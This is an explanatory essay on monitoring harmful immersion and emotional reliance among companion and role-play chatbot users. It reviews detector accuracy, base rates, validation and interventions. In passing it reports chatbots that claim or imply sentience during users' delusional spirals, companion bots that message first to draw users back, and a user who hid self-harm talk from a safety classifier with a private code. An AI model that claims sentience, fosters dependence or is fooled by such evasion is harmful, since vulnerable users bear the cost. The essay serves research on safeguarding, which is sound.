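Of the five most common behaviors, deference seems the most worrying. It appeared alongside a harm about 23 times for every 100 deferential messages, compared with about 6 times for every 100 messages that treated the chatbot as a genuine companion. The raw counts were closer, at 20 and 27, because coders marked companionship five times as often. All of these harms come from 12 people, though, so one or two people could account for the difference.

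Some of the harms are also mild or doubtful. One user said that comforting conversations with a chatbot called Hush had brought out a loneliness the user hadn't noticed before. Nguyen and colleagues class this as a negative emotion that the relationship brought out, but noticing one's loneliness may be the first step toward doing something about it. In a more serious case, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, as many people would want it to, and she then said that she felt self-hatred and couldn't afford one.

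### Trust, deference, exclusivity and distress

Several of the behaviors sound alike, and the differences matter because some are ordinary parts of asking for advice.

A user shows trust by taking the chatbot's opinion seriously. One man kept asking a Character.AI bot called Psychologist about a girl whose behavior toward him had changed. He wanted to know whether he should just carry on with his life, which is the sort of question people often ask their friends.

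In deference, the user goes further and hands the judgment to the chatbot. A woman discussing her boyfriend with a chatbot told it she would hold it responsible if the couple broke up and things went badly. Nguyen and colleagues also use the man's question about carrying on with his life as an example of deference, so the same message can carry both labels. A reader often can't tell from a question alone whether the user will weigh the answer or simply obey it.

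A claim of exclusivity is about how the chatbot compares with other people. If the woman had written that nobody else could ever understand her the way the chatbot did, she would have been making such a claim, even if she ignored all its advice.

Distress came in several forms. When a man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, it asked his name. He furiously demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Coders called this distress at a broken role, since he was angry that it had failed as a confidant. Another user told her chatbot that it sometimes seemed not to care whether she came back. That was attachment distress, because she feared for the relationship. The man might have been just as angry with a helpline that put him on hold, so his anger is weaker evidence of attachment than her fear.

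### Testing the detectors

A service with millions of users can't have five people read every chat, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could apply the labels. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own computers without sending intimate chats to another company. For each behavior, a model received one user message with up to five messages on either side and output yes or no.

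Each test set had four messages without the behavior for every one with it. Half of the messages without it showed another behavior on the list, to make the task harder, and the rest showed none. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. To pass, a detector needed an F1 of at least 0.70 for identifying messages with the behavior, and an average of at least 0.80 between that score and the F1 for identifying messages without it.

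On a test with 20 messages that show deference and 80 that don't, a detector would barely pass if it found 14 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 6 of the 80. A larger share of its flags would be wrong in real chats, where far fewer than one message in five shows any given behavior.

Twelve of the 14 behaviors passed in "at least one configuration". The researchers tested each model, and a majority vote of all three, with three kinds of prompt and with step-by-step reasoning on or off, which gives 24 configurations per behavior. Taking the best of 24 makes the results look better than a service should expect. No single model passed all 12 behaviors. Only GLM passed on feeling less alone, and only Gemma passed on genuine companion, with an F1 of exactly 0.70.

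Some of the highest scores are based on very few transcripts or people. Feeling less alone scored 1.00 but appeared in only four transcripts. In every configuration, the models found none, half or all of the test examples, as would happen if there were only two. Attachment distress scored 0.955, but all 27 of its examples come from two people. A detector that works on both of them may not recognize the same fear in someone else's words. Even if the two were a random sample of users, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people it works on would run from 16 to 100 percent. Nguyen and colleagues kept each person's messages out of the examples shown to the model, which stopped it from copying that person's phrasing, but the score is still based on only two people.

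The two behaviors that every configuration missed entirely were compulsive return and no need for others. These are close to the warning signs that clinicians care about most, repeated failed attempts to stop and the loss of other relationships. There was only one example of the first behavior and five of the second, so the failures are weak evidence about the models and more useful as a guide to where to look. Dozens of the Reddit writers in the UBC study described relapsing, but people may be more likely to tell other people about it than to tell the chatbot they are trying to quit. Relapse also takes place across sessions, and many donated histories covered a single evening. A company could find Paul's four deletions more easily in his account history than in his messages.

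### The missing role-play

Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 role-play transcripts, more than a quarter of the total. They had good reason, since a character's distress may not be the user's. But this excluded the most immersive kind of use, so the results can't show how often people like Paul are in trouble or whether the detectors would identify them.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same donation, left out even more. It counts 553 transcripts, apparently because it treats each chat separately. The researchers removed role-play in which the user was a narrator or a fictional character, along with chats that hardly got past a greeting. They kept 145 transcripts, including 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

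Many people use these services for role-play. Character.AI has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play and storytelling on the platform. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, kept role-play chats in its analysis and sorted the donated chats by topic. One chat was a romance between members of different species, and in another the user played a strict parent facing a rebellious child. A third, also classed as role-play, was an intimate talk with a romantic partner about "personal struggles, and insecurities". It is unclear from the summary whether the insecurities were the user's or the character's.

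This ambiguity also remains in the chats left after pure role-play is removed. One of the 12 people with a recorded harm was talking to a chatbot as an ex-partner after a fictional breakup, and another was in an imagined flirtation. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate treating a chatbot as a genuine companion with someone who asked it about its life as a spy. That person may have been playing along, and such cases could help explain why this behavior was the hardest to detect of the 12 behaviors that passed.

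One way around the problem is to ask the user. For *Beyond Her* (2026), researchers built a role-play service that prompted people every five minutes to report their mood with an emoji. Paul could then report that he felt fine while playing a grieving knight. But the prompts would interrupt the immersion researchers want to study, and a cheerful emoji at half past two wouldn't show that he had a class at nine. A reader could also look for places where the user steps out of the story. If Paul writes in brackets that he really has to sleep and then carries on for another hour, a reader learns more from that than from anything his knight says. Nobody seems to have tested how often such remarks appear or how well they match people's lives.

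### Reliance and attachment in Claude conversations

Anthropic can search far more conversations than volunteers will donate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar cases.

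"Disempowerment" here means that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for each of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in about 8 percent of them.

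The researchers also rated reliance and attachment, which they treat as conditions that may make disempowerment more likely. In one group of severe cases, people asked Claude about almost everything before doing it, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about message limits and came back compulsively after saying they would act on their own. Nguyen and colleagues found very similar behavior only once, but it does show up in transcripts when the sample is large enough. Among people with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter seemed to have no working support from others, but most had some.

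In a group of severe attachment cases, people gave Claude a name, an anniversary and a file of shared memories to carry from one chat to the next. In more than half of these cases, the user said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role-play. This helps a reader interpret the rest of the conversation, but when the user doesn't say, the reader has to guess whether it is role-play.

The ratings are rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has just four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that always chose "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. Some of the people rated as treating the AI as an authority were doing creative role-play or were programmers whose code contained the comment "Problem solved, my master".

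Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately, so someone who opened a new chat every night for a month would look the same as 30 people who each chatted on one night. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software, so the rates, like OpenAI's for ChatGPT, are weak evidence about services built around characters.

User ratings from a separate set of conversations show why satisfaction is a poor test of safety. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when people had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, but those ratings came after the message was sent. Someone who is up at three in the morning enjoying a story may likewise rate it highly, then regret the lost sleep the next day.

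### The chatbot's half of the conversation

A transcript also records what the chatbot did, which a questionnaire can't capture well. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses chats between ten people and a companion chatbot, covering 430 days of use in total. The chatbot wrote first on 217 of those days. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but if the same is true elsewhere, a long run of daily use may partly reflect a service that keeps sending messages. A company should therefore check who wrote first before treating such a run as a sign of compulsion.

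Chu and colleagues studied how chatbots reply when users are distressed, ask for help or express strong beliefs. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot in Hwang and colleagues' study, tended to give advice. Replika asked questions and stayed warm. Character.AI's replies followed no single pattern, probably because users had created so many different characters. Over four weekly sessions, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

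Chu and colleagues see this as a loss of useful friction, because a question can make someone stop and think. A more innocent explanation is that the chatbot had the earlier sessions in its memory and may have needed to ask less. The model that labeled the replies missed about two-thirds of the cases in which human readers saw the chatbot disagree, set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere. The study is therefore better evidence about how often chatbots ask questions, which the model identified well, than about how often they do any of these things.

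### Chats from people who developed delusions

The most alarming transcripts come from people whose beliefs changed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people. Many came through a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and some had already told their stories to journalists. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved claims that the AI was sentient. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

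The researchers wrote 28 codes for user and chatbot messages and had a language model apply them. The model labeled 15.5 percent of user messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2 percent of chatbot messages as ones in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Romantic talk may not be what kept people chatting, because someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot would probably chat longer anyway.

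These codes can't be used to identify delusional users. The study had no comparison group, and Moore and colleagues say that many of the behaviors also occur in ordinary chats. Nadia's story, for example, might contain declarations of love, a machine that becomes conscious and a plot to kill a tyrant. The researchers revised their instructions many times to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. Two of the researchers checked by hand the 133 messages it had flagged as expressing violent thoughts toward others and found that only 82 did.

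Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a model came from conversations with GPT-4o, an older model, so newer ones might not have the same problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested this by giving more recent chatbots 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The newer chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of such spirals.

Delusion is a different problem from harmful immersion. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite evidence against it. Paul, like a compulsive daydreamer, knows that his story is invented but can't stop, so telling him that his knight isn't real wouldn't make him go to bed earlier. Someone with a delusion might talk to a chatbot for only half an hour a day, sleep well, and still leave their job because they believe it has revealed a new law of physics. An alert based on hours or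 failed attempts to quit would miss that person. An alert based on strange beliefs would miss Paul and might flag Nadia's plot.

Some cases are harder to classify. A teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. That is a sign of very deep immersion, but it isn't a delusion, because the teenager noticed the confusion and doubted the memory. Calling a relationship with Claude "real" isn't necessarily a delusion either, since a person may mean only that their feelings are real.

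Immersion can also turn into delusion. One of the 19 people began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A single case from a group selected for delusions can't show how often this happens, but it does mean that a service shouldn't assume that a user who started with a story still thinks of it as fiction.

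## Which signals to monitor, and how often an alert would be wrong

Clinicians look for signs of harmful immersion in how a person lives, while usage records and transcripts show what the person does in the app. The table lists eight of the clinicians' signs and the traces each might leave in that data. The last column rates how well each sign separates harmful immersion from heavy use. These ratings are rough judgments based on research on daydreaming, games and chatbots, because nobody seems to have tested the whole list on chatbot users. An asterisk marks signs that occur mostly offline, where the company can't see them.

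| Sign | What usage records could show | What text could show | Innocent explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to stop | Several deletions, each followed by a return | A promise to quit, then more chatting | The user left over price or privacy, then changed their mind | Strong, but only for people who try to quit |
| Preference for the fantasy over real life* | Very little | The user says, out of character, that they would rather live in the story | A disability keeps the user at home, and the story is the best part of the day | Moderate |
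| Distress when interrupted | Dozens of attempts to reconnect during an outage | Panic or anger when the service or a character changes | A novelist has lost a chapter | Weak, because keen users get upset too |
| Difficulty returning to other activities* | A return within minutes of logging off, on most nights | The user can't think about anything else | The connection dropped, or a writer had an idea | Moderate, from surveys of gamers |
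| Lost sleep* | The last message moves from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. on weeknights, for weeks | The user mentions being exhausted or having to get up soon | Night shifts, a new baby or the wrong time zone | Weak for late use alone |
| Neglected duties* | Chatting at times that used to be empty, such as weekday mornings | The user mentions missed classes or deadlines | A holiday, a new timetable or a novel to finish | Strong if the user blames the chatbot, otherwise weak |
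| Withdrawal from people* | Weekend breaks disappear | The user has stopped seeing friends | The friends moved away, or the user is ill | Moderate |
| Relief from bad feelings | Nothing specific | The user thanks the chatbot for comfort | Ordinary coping | Weak |

Five of the eight signs have an asterisk, including all the kinds of damage that define harmful immersion. The company can see that Paul was chatting at three in the morning, but not whether he then slept until noon or got up for a nine o'clock class.

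His messages could fill this gap if he mentioned the class, but people leave a lot out even when they are asking for help. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss.

A clear mention of a problem may still not point to the chatbot. In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues read, one woman asked how she could graduate when her attendance was so poor. She was neglecting a duty, but she was also in despair and having trouble with her family, and she didn't blame the chatbot in her question. A teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* was more explicit, describing almost daily use "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". That description covers three rows of the table,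 but a company would learn of it only if the teenager wrote it to the chatbot.

Late-night use is easy to count but hard to interpret. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the chats of 766 people with their answers to a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2 percent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., versus 9.7 percent for everyone else. Sehgal and colleagues point out that insomnia, shift work or caring for a relative could explain the difference.

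Repeated surveys of Character.AI users provide some evidence on withdrawal from people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being through less contact with humans. A company's records show how much time a user spends with the chatbot, but not how much contact they have with other people.

Relief may even be misleading. In *Beyond Her*, 102 people used a role-play service for a week and then stopped for a week. Those who were depressed, lonely or anxious at the start felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more, and some were more depressed after the week without it. Every participant had to stop, so the study can't separate the effects of chatting from those of losing the chatbot. Still, a monitor that treated cheerful messages as a sign of safety could miss people who feel worse as soon as they log off.

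### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service has a million users, 2.5 percent of them (25,000 people) are harmfully immersed, and its monitor has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The monitor flags 22,500 of the 25,000. It also flags 5 percent of the other 975,000, which is 48,750 people. So only about 32 percent of its alerts are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for a rarer and a more common problem. The last column shows the results if the service acted only when two independent, equally accurate monitors both flagged the same person.

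| Share of users affected | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Share correct if two independent alerts are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% | 33% |
| 2.5% | 22,500 | 48,750 | 32% | 89% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 97% |

The 2.5 percent is the Israeli estimate for maladaptive daydreaming, and the 0.15 percent is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. The 10 percent is a guess at what a service built around role-play might find. None of these shares measures harmful immersion in chatbots. A company that doesn't know which share is closest to the rate among its own users can't know whether most of its alerts are right, even if it has tested the monitor carefully.

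The assumed accuracy is also generous. Sehgal and colleagues trained software to identify people with at least moderate depressive symptoms from the language of their chats. It found 49 percent of them, and 34 percent of the people it flagged had such symptoms. Flagging people at random would have done only a little worse, since about 25 percent of the whole sample had such symptoms. These figures imply a specificity of about 68 percent. If a monitor for harmful immersion were that accurate and the problem affected 2.5 percent of users, fewer than 4 percent of its alerts would be correct. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their model is too weak for screening.

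A better monitor can also raise many wrong alerts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested one on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model searched conversations for talk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians then read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged, and found such talk in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so five of its 11 alerts were wrong even though its specificity was 99.2 percent. Harmful immersion is also harder for clinicians to recognize from a transcript than talk of suicide.

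The signals that message-level detectors look for are even rarer. In the donated chats, fewer than one user message in a hundred showed deference to the chatbot. At that rate, if a detector barely passed Nguyen and colleagues' test, only about 6 percent of its flags would be correct. Their best detector for deference did much better on the test, but they caution that nobody has checked its precision at realistic rates.

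### Why a second alert helps less than it should

A service could reduce wrong alerts by requiring two monitors to flag the same person. If 2.5 percent of a million users were affected and the monitors were independent, both would flag 20,250 of the affected people and about 2,440 of the others, so 89 percent of the double alerts would be correct. However, the service would miss 19 percent of affected people instead of 10 percent.

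The calculation assumes that the second monitor's mistakes are independent of the first one's, but the same harmless behavior can mislead both. Ruth, a hypothetical novelist, drafts a grim war story with a chatbot every night until 2 a.m. She sets off an alert this week because of her hours and her characters' despair. Next week she will still be writing the same book at the same hours and will set it off again, so the second alert will provide almost no new information about her.

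A few people like Ruth can undo most of the benefit of requiring two alerts. Suppose half of the 48,750 false alerts come from people whose habits always set off both monitors, and the other half are chance errors. Requiring two alerts would still leave about 25,000 false ones, and only 45 percent of the double alerts would be correct.

The same problem affects repeated readings by one model. The model that searched Ash conversations read each one four times, and an alert required at least three positive readings. This removes some random errors, but a model that mistakes a figure of speech for a threat will probably do so again. Even with this rule, five alerts were false.

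Notes carried over between conversations could spread errors too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If a note recorded Ruth's plot as her own despair, every later alert that relied on it would repeat the mistake. Still, monitoring has to connect conversations somehow, because no single chat can show that someone keeps failing to quit.

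Misses repeat as well. If a text monitor overlooks Paul because he writes only about dragons, checking again next week won't help.

Acting on any single weekly alert would be worse. If 5 percent of unaffected users set off a false alert each week, and those users were a random selection every time, 93 percent would have at least one within a year. In practice the total would be lower, because people like Ruth would set off many of the alerts.

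### Better alerts

One improvement is to compare people with their own past, so that Ruth would set off an alert only when she started a new book. Some evidence favors looking at change. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) surveyed young adults and found that groups with different levels of self-reported dependence differed in frequency of use and in change in use over time, but not in session length, which laws on companion chatbots tend to emphasize. Participants reported these changes from memory, so the result may not hold for usage logs.

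The company also has to choose what to compare. An alert for rising hours would flag Nadia but miss Paul, whose sessions have moved later without getting longer, while an alert for later weeknight finishes would do the opposite. Gradual changes can also be missed. Someone who logs off ten minutes later each week will be up more than four hours later after six months, but a monitor that compares each week with the previous month will never detect a large jump. A person who was already in trouble when they joined has no healthy period to compare with.

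Another improvement is to require two signals that a single innocent cause is unlikely to produce together. Taking one from the logs and the other from the text isn't enough, because Ruth's book explains both her hours and her gloomy messages, and a disability could explain both long hours and a stated preference for the story. Four failed attempts to quit and a lasting shift to nighttime use would be a better pair, since a novel might explain the second but probably not the first.

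The service could also ask flagged users a short question about their lives offline, which no log records. Suppose everyone flagged at the 2.5 percent rate answers this question, which has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. That would leave 18,000 correct alerts and 4,875 false ones, so 79 percent would be correct. In total, the service would miss 28 percent of affected people. Ruth could answer that she is sleeping well and finishing her book.

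No one seems to have validated such a question for harmful immersion in chatbots, but there are candidates. Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz suggest that the daydreaming questionnaire's items on impairment may separate sufferers from harmless daydreamers better than its other items do. Strojny and Strojny's statements about how easily players forget a game would need little rewording. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that clinicians ask whether people talk to friends and family less because of the chatbot, and whether they have felt distressed when they couldn't use it. The first question better separates Paul from Nadia, because she also gets irritable during outages. Any question would need testing, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that existing dependence scales didn't match young adults' own reports of being dependent.

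People might answer a machine fairly honestly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes a clinical screening interview with a virtual human in which participants who believed the interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves. But they had no reason to think the interviewer could lock them out of something they loved. Paul might say he was fine just to avoid being locked out.

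Finally, clinicians could interview a random sample of the people flagged each month. With 100 interviews, a service could estimate the share of correct alerts to within about nine percentage points. The interviews would also show which innocent explanations keep recurring, though they wouldn't correct the other alerts. Without interviews, a service can count its alerts but can't tell how many are right.

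### Telling fiction from disclosure

Every text signal in the table is also harder to interpret on a role-play service, because Paul may be writing as himself or as his knight.

Some systems don't try to distinguish fiction from real distress. Anthropic describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations with Claude for talk of suicide or self-harm, that flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centered on suicide. Flagging both makes sense if an alert leads only to an offer of help, since a mistaken offer would only briefly annoy a novelist. It makes less sense for harmful immersion, where nearly everyone being monitored is writing fiction.

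Researchers have mostly either removed role-play by hand, which leaves out people like Paul, or told a model to allow for it, which is unreliable. Another approach is to give users a way to speak outside the story. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether chatbots follow the rules of a role under many kinds of user behavior. Under one rule, a chatbot playing a villain must stay in character during ordinary fictional conflict, but calm things down at once if the player uses the safeword "lantern", asks to stop or shows real distress. The chatbot breaks this rule if it treats the safeword as a weakness to exploit in the story.

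A safeword is unambiguous because it has no place in the plot, and it works for someone who finds a scene upsetting. But Paul's trouble is that he doesn't want the scene to end, so he would have little reason to say "lantern". *RoleFUZZER* also tests how the chatbot responds, not whether a monitor can sort millions of old messages into fiction and disclosure.

Asking people how they feel avoids having to guess from their messages. *Beyond Her* did this because it considered automatic mood detection too limited, as text expresses emotions only weakly. A service could similarly ask at the end of a session whether anything in the story was also true of the user's life. It could also give more weight to remarks that fit the facts of the session. If Paul's knight says at 2:40 a.m. that he has a chemistry class at nine, Paul is probably talking about himself, because the class fits his life and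 not the knight's. These ideas are plausible but apparently untested. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well a monitor's reading of role-play matches what users say they meant.

Sorting the lines correctly wouldn't settle everything either. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!" Affirmative Narration as Interactional Strategy* (2026) explains that players of live-action role-playing games use "bleed" to mean a character's feelings spilling over into the player's own thoughts and actions. If the knight's brother dies in the story, for example, Paul might really be miserable until Thursday. Bleed can also be pleasant, so it isn't in itself a sign of harm.

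Users can also disguise real disclosures. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier didn't flag the messages.

### How to validate a monitor

A convincing study would compare alerts with what clinicians learn about users' lives. Researchers would set the monitor's rules in advance, run it on a role-play service, and invite both flagged and unflagged users to a structured interview. Two clinicians who didn't know who had been flagged would judge separately whether each person's use met the definition of harmful immersion. The study would need two because experts disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

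The interviews would cover what the service has no record of. With participants' consent, the researchers could add data from sleep trackers, attendance records and a friend or relative's account. Participants could also go through some of their role-play and mark the lines that were really about themselves. The researchers could then use those answers to score how well a monitor separates fiction from disclosure.

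Most of the work in measuring sensitivity is checking users the model did not flag. Clinicians found only six cases in the 600 Ash conversations, so although the model caught all six, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent. To measure a sensitivity of around 90 percent to within six points, researchers would need about 100 affected people. If 2.5 percent of users are affected, finding that many would mean interviewing 4,000 randomly chosen users.

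Interviewing mostly flagged users would be cheaper, but it would reveal little about the people the monitor misses. With the accuracy assumed earlier, 1,500 interviews with unflagged users would find only about four affected people. A compromise is to interview extra people who fell just short of an alert, since misses are most likely among them. Researchers would then have to weight the results to reflect the whole user base. Stamatis and colleagues did something similar to this extra sampling with 318 conversations that their model had flagged in only one or two of its four readings.

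The sample should include enough novelists, night workers, disabled people and people with ADHD to report the error rate for each group, since a monitor could do well on average and still usually be wrong about one of them. Researchers should also record who does not take part. In Israel, nine of the 24 students invited to an interview about daydreaming did not come, and people who are up until 3 a.m. may be especially likely to miss an appointment.

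The researchers should then follow everyone for six months or a year, including people who were fine at the first interview. If people with early alerts developed problems more often than similar users without them, the monitor would be predicting harm and not just detecting harm that had already happened. A final test on a different service would show whether the monitor detects harmful immersion or only the habits of one company's users.

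## What happens when a service intervenes

Even a correct alert won't help Paul unless the service responds in a useful way. It could do anything from showing him a chart of his hours to closing his account. The table lists eight responses in rough order of severity. Because many alerts will be wrong, it also shows how each response would harm Nadia.

| Response | What Paul would notice | Cost to Nadia if the alert were wrong |
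|---|---|---|
| Usage dashboard | A chart of his hours and finishing times | Almost nothing |
| Break reminder | A message after an hour suggesting a pause | A moment's irritation |
| Change in the chatbot's replies | A knight who brings scenes to a close | A duller story |
| Check-in question | A question about his sleep and his classes | A minute, and perhaps some embarrassment |
| Referral to help | A link to a counselor or a self-help program | Worry about a problem she doesn't have |
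| Time limit | The story stops after two hours, or at midnight | Part of her evening |
| Alert to a parent or contact | A call from his mother | An awkward conversation and some privacy |
| Loss of access | No more story | Her hobby, and characters she is fond of |

Gambling companies have tested several of the milder responses by randomly assigning them to thousands of customers. The results are a useful guide, although stopping for the night saves a gambler money and would mainly give Paul more sleep.

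### Dashboards and personalized feedback

A dashboard can help only if people cut back when they see how much they are doing. Personalized feedback for gamblers relies on the same effect, for example by telling them how much they have bet and lost. *Personalized feedback interventions for indicated prevention of gambling disorder* (Smith, Free and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 randomized trials with 9,869 participants. Right after the feedback, people who received it were better off by 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. At later follow-ups the difference was 0.10, still very small but statistically significant.

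Feedback worked better when a therapist helped deliver it (0.18) than when none did (0.03). The trials with therapists may have differed in other ways too, but a chart in an app's settings involves no therapist, so it probably won't help much.

Telling people how their use compares with other people's may affect them more than telling them their own totals. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes a pop-up shown to online gamblers who had played 1,000 games in a row. Those who saw a message that very few players exceed that number in one session had shorter sessions than those who saw a general message about responsible gambling. A chatbot service could show a similar comparison, but Nadia would see it as well as Paul, since they both chat for three hours, and her unusually long use isn't a problem.

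### Break reminders

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025, and Character.AI introduced a notice that appears after an hour of chatting. Users can dismiss these messages immediately. Some gambling sites make people stop, so results from those sites probably overstate how well a reminder works.

The Norwegian state gambling operator Norsk Tipping already locked customers out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. For five weeks in spring 2020, it randomly gave some of them breaks of 5 or 15 minutes instead. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) analyzed almost 157,000 breaks taken by 21,129 players. After a 15-minute break, players stayed away longer than they had to, and the extra time was disproportionate to the length of the break. Once they returned, though, the longer breaks made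 no difference to how much they bet. Showing them the day's wins and losses during the break didn't help either. Every group had a break, so the trial can't show how a 90-second break compares with no break.

A follow-up study, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), found that people given longer breaks were also more likely to click a logout button and seemed to accept the longer wait. When Norsk Tipping returned to 90-second breaks for everyone, only a fraction of the effect remained, mainly among people who had been through many long breaks. Breaks therefore seem to affect the session they interrupt more than the habit itself.

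Breaks could also backfire. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Reported craving to continue was highest among those who then had to wait eight minutes, lower among those who waited three, and lowest among those who had no break. Students playing without real money are a poor model for Paul, but a break in the middle of a duel might leave him thinking about the duel. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot service could wait for the end of a scene, or have the story reach one, before starting a break.

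### Changing what the chatbot says

The simplest change a service can make is to stop inviting people back. One companion chatbot described earlier wrote first on about half of the days its users chatted. University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* reports a randomized trial of a similar change with 227 Australians who bet regularly on sports and races. Over two weeks, people who didn't get emails, texts or notifications from their betting company placed 23 percent fewer bets and spent 39 percent less than people who did. They also reported 67 percent fewer short-term harms, such as distress about their gambling.

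The trial was small and short, and a free bet is a stronger lure than a message from a chatbot playing a knight. Even so, turning off such messages is a promising option for a chatbot company because it doesn't depend on accurate alerts. The company could do it for everyone, and Nadia would lose very little.

There is less evidence for making the chatbot colder. The experiments with imagined chatbots hint that it might make people keener to see their friends but somewhat reduce their wellbeing, though the MIT and OpenAI trial gave this little support. Some users' anger at a distracted or forgetful companion suggests that a sudden loss of warmth might also hurt people who are attached to a character.

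Another approach is for the chatbot to stay warm but encourage users to turn to other people. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to respond to signs of emotional reliance by encouraging real-world relationships. It tested whether the replies followed its guidelines, but that doesn't show whether they led users to contact other people.

The right suggestion may depend on the user. Judging by the Reddit accounts that Shen and colleagues studied, seeing more people seems to suit companion users better than role-players, so Paul might benefit more from a suggestion to write the next chapter himself.

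### Check-in questions and phone calls

A service could also ask Paul how he is sleeping. Shen and colleagues cite research in which monitoring showed promise for reducing problematic smartphone use, and note that designers have tried chatbots that prompt people to reflect. But the strongest results for contacting people directly come from a trial in which a person telephoned the participants.

*Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of customers from the top 0.5 percent of spenders at Norsk Tipping. The researchers formed 1,003 groups of three, matched on age, sex and losses. In each group, one customer was assigned to get a phone call about their spending, one a letter and one nothing. The table shows how much their gambling fell over the next 12 months, measured by theoretical loss, the amount someone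 would lose on average given their bets.

| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss |
|---|---|
| Phone call | 30% |
| Letter | 13% |
| None | 7% |

These figures cover only the 596 groups in which the call and the letter went as planned. People who answer the phone and talk about their losses may be more ready to change than people who don't. But the call still worked better than no contact when the researchers counted everyone as originally assigned. More than 93 percent of the customers were still with the company a year later, so the calls didn't drive many of them away.

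The operator chose these people only by how much they spent, without assessing who had a problem. A chatbot company could call its heaviest users too, but phone calls are expensive. At the accuracy and prevalence assumed earlier, a service with a million users would flag about 71,000 of them, and a 15-minute call to each would take almost 18,000 hours. An automated question would cost far less, but the Norwegian trial doesn't show whether people would respond to it as they did to a human voice.

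### Referral to treatment

Before referring Paul for treatment, a service would want to know that it works for people like him. The closest evidence is *Mindfulness Meditation and Self-Monitoring Reduced Maladaptive Daydreaming Symptoms* (Herscu, Somer and colleagues, 2023), a trial of an eight-session, self-guided online program for maladaptive daydreaming.

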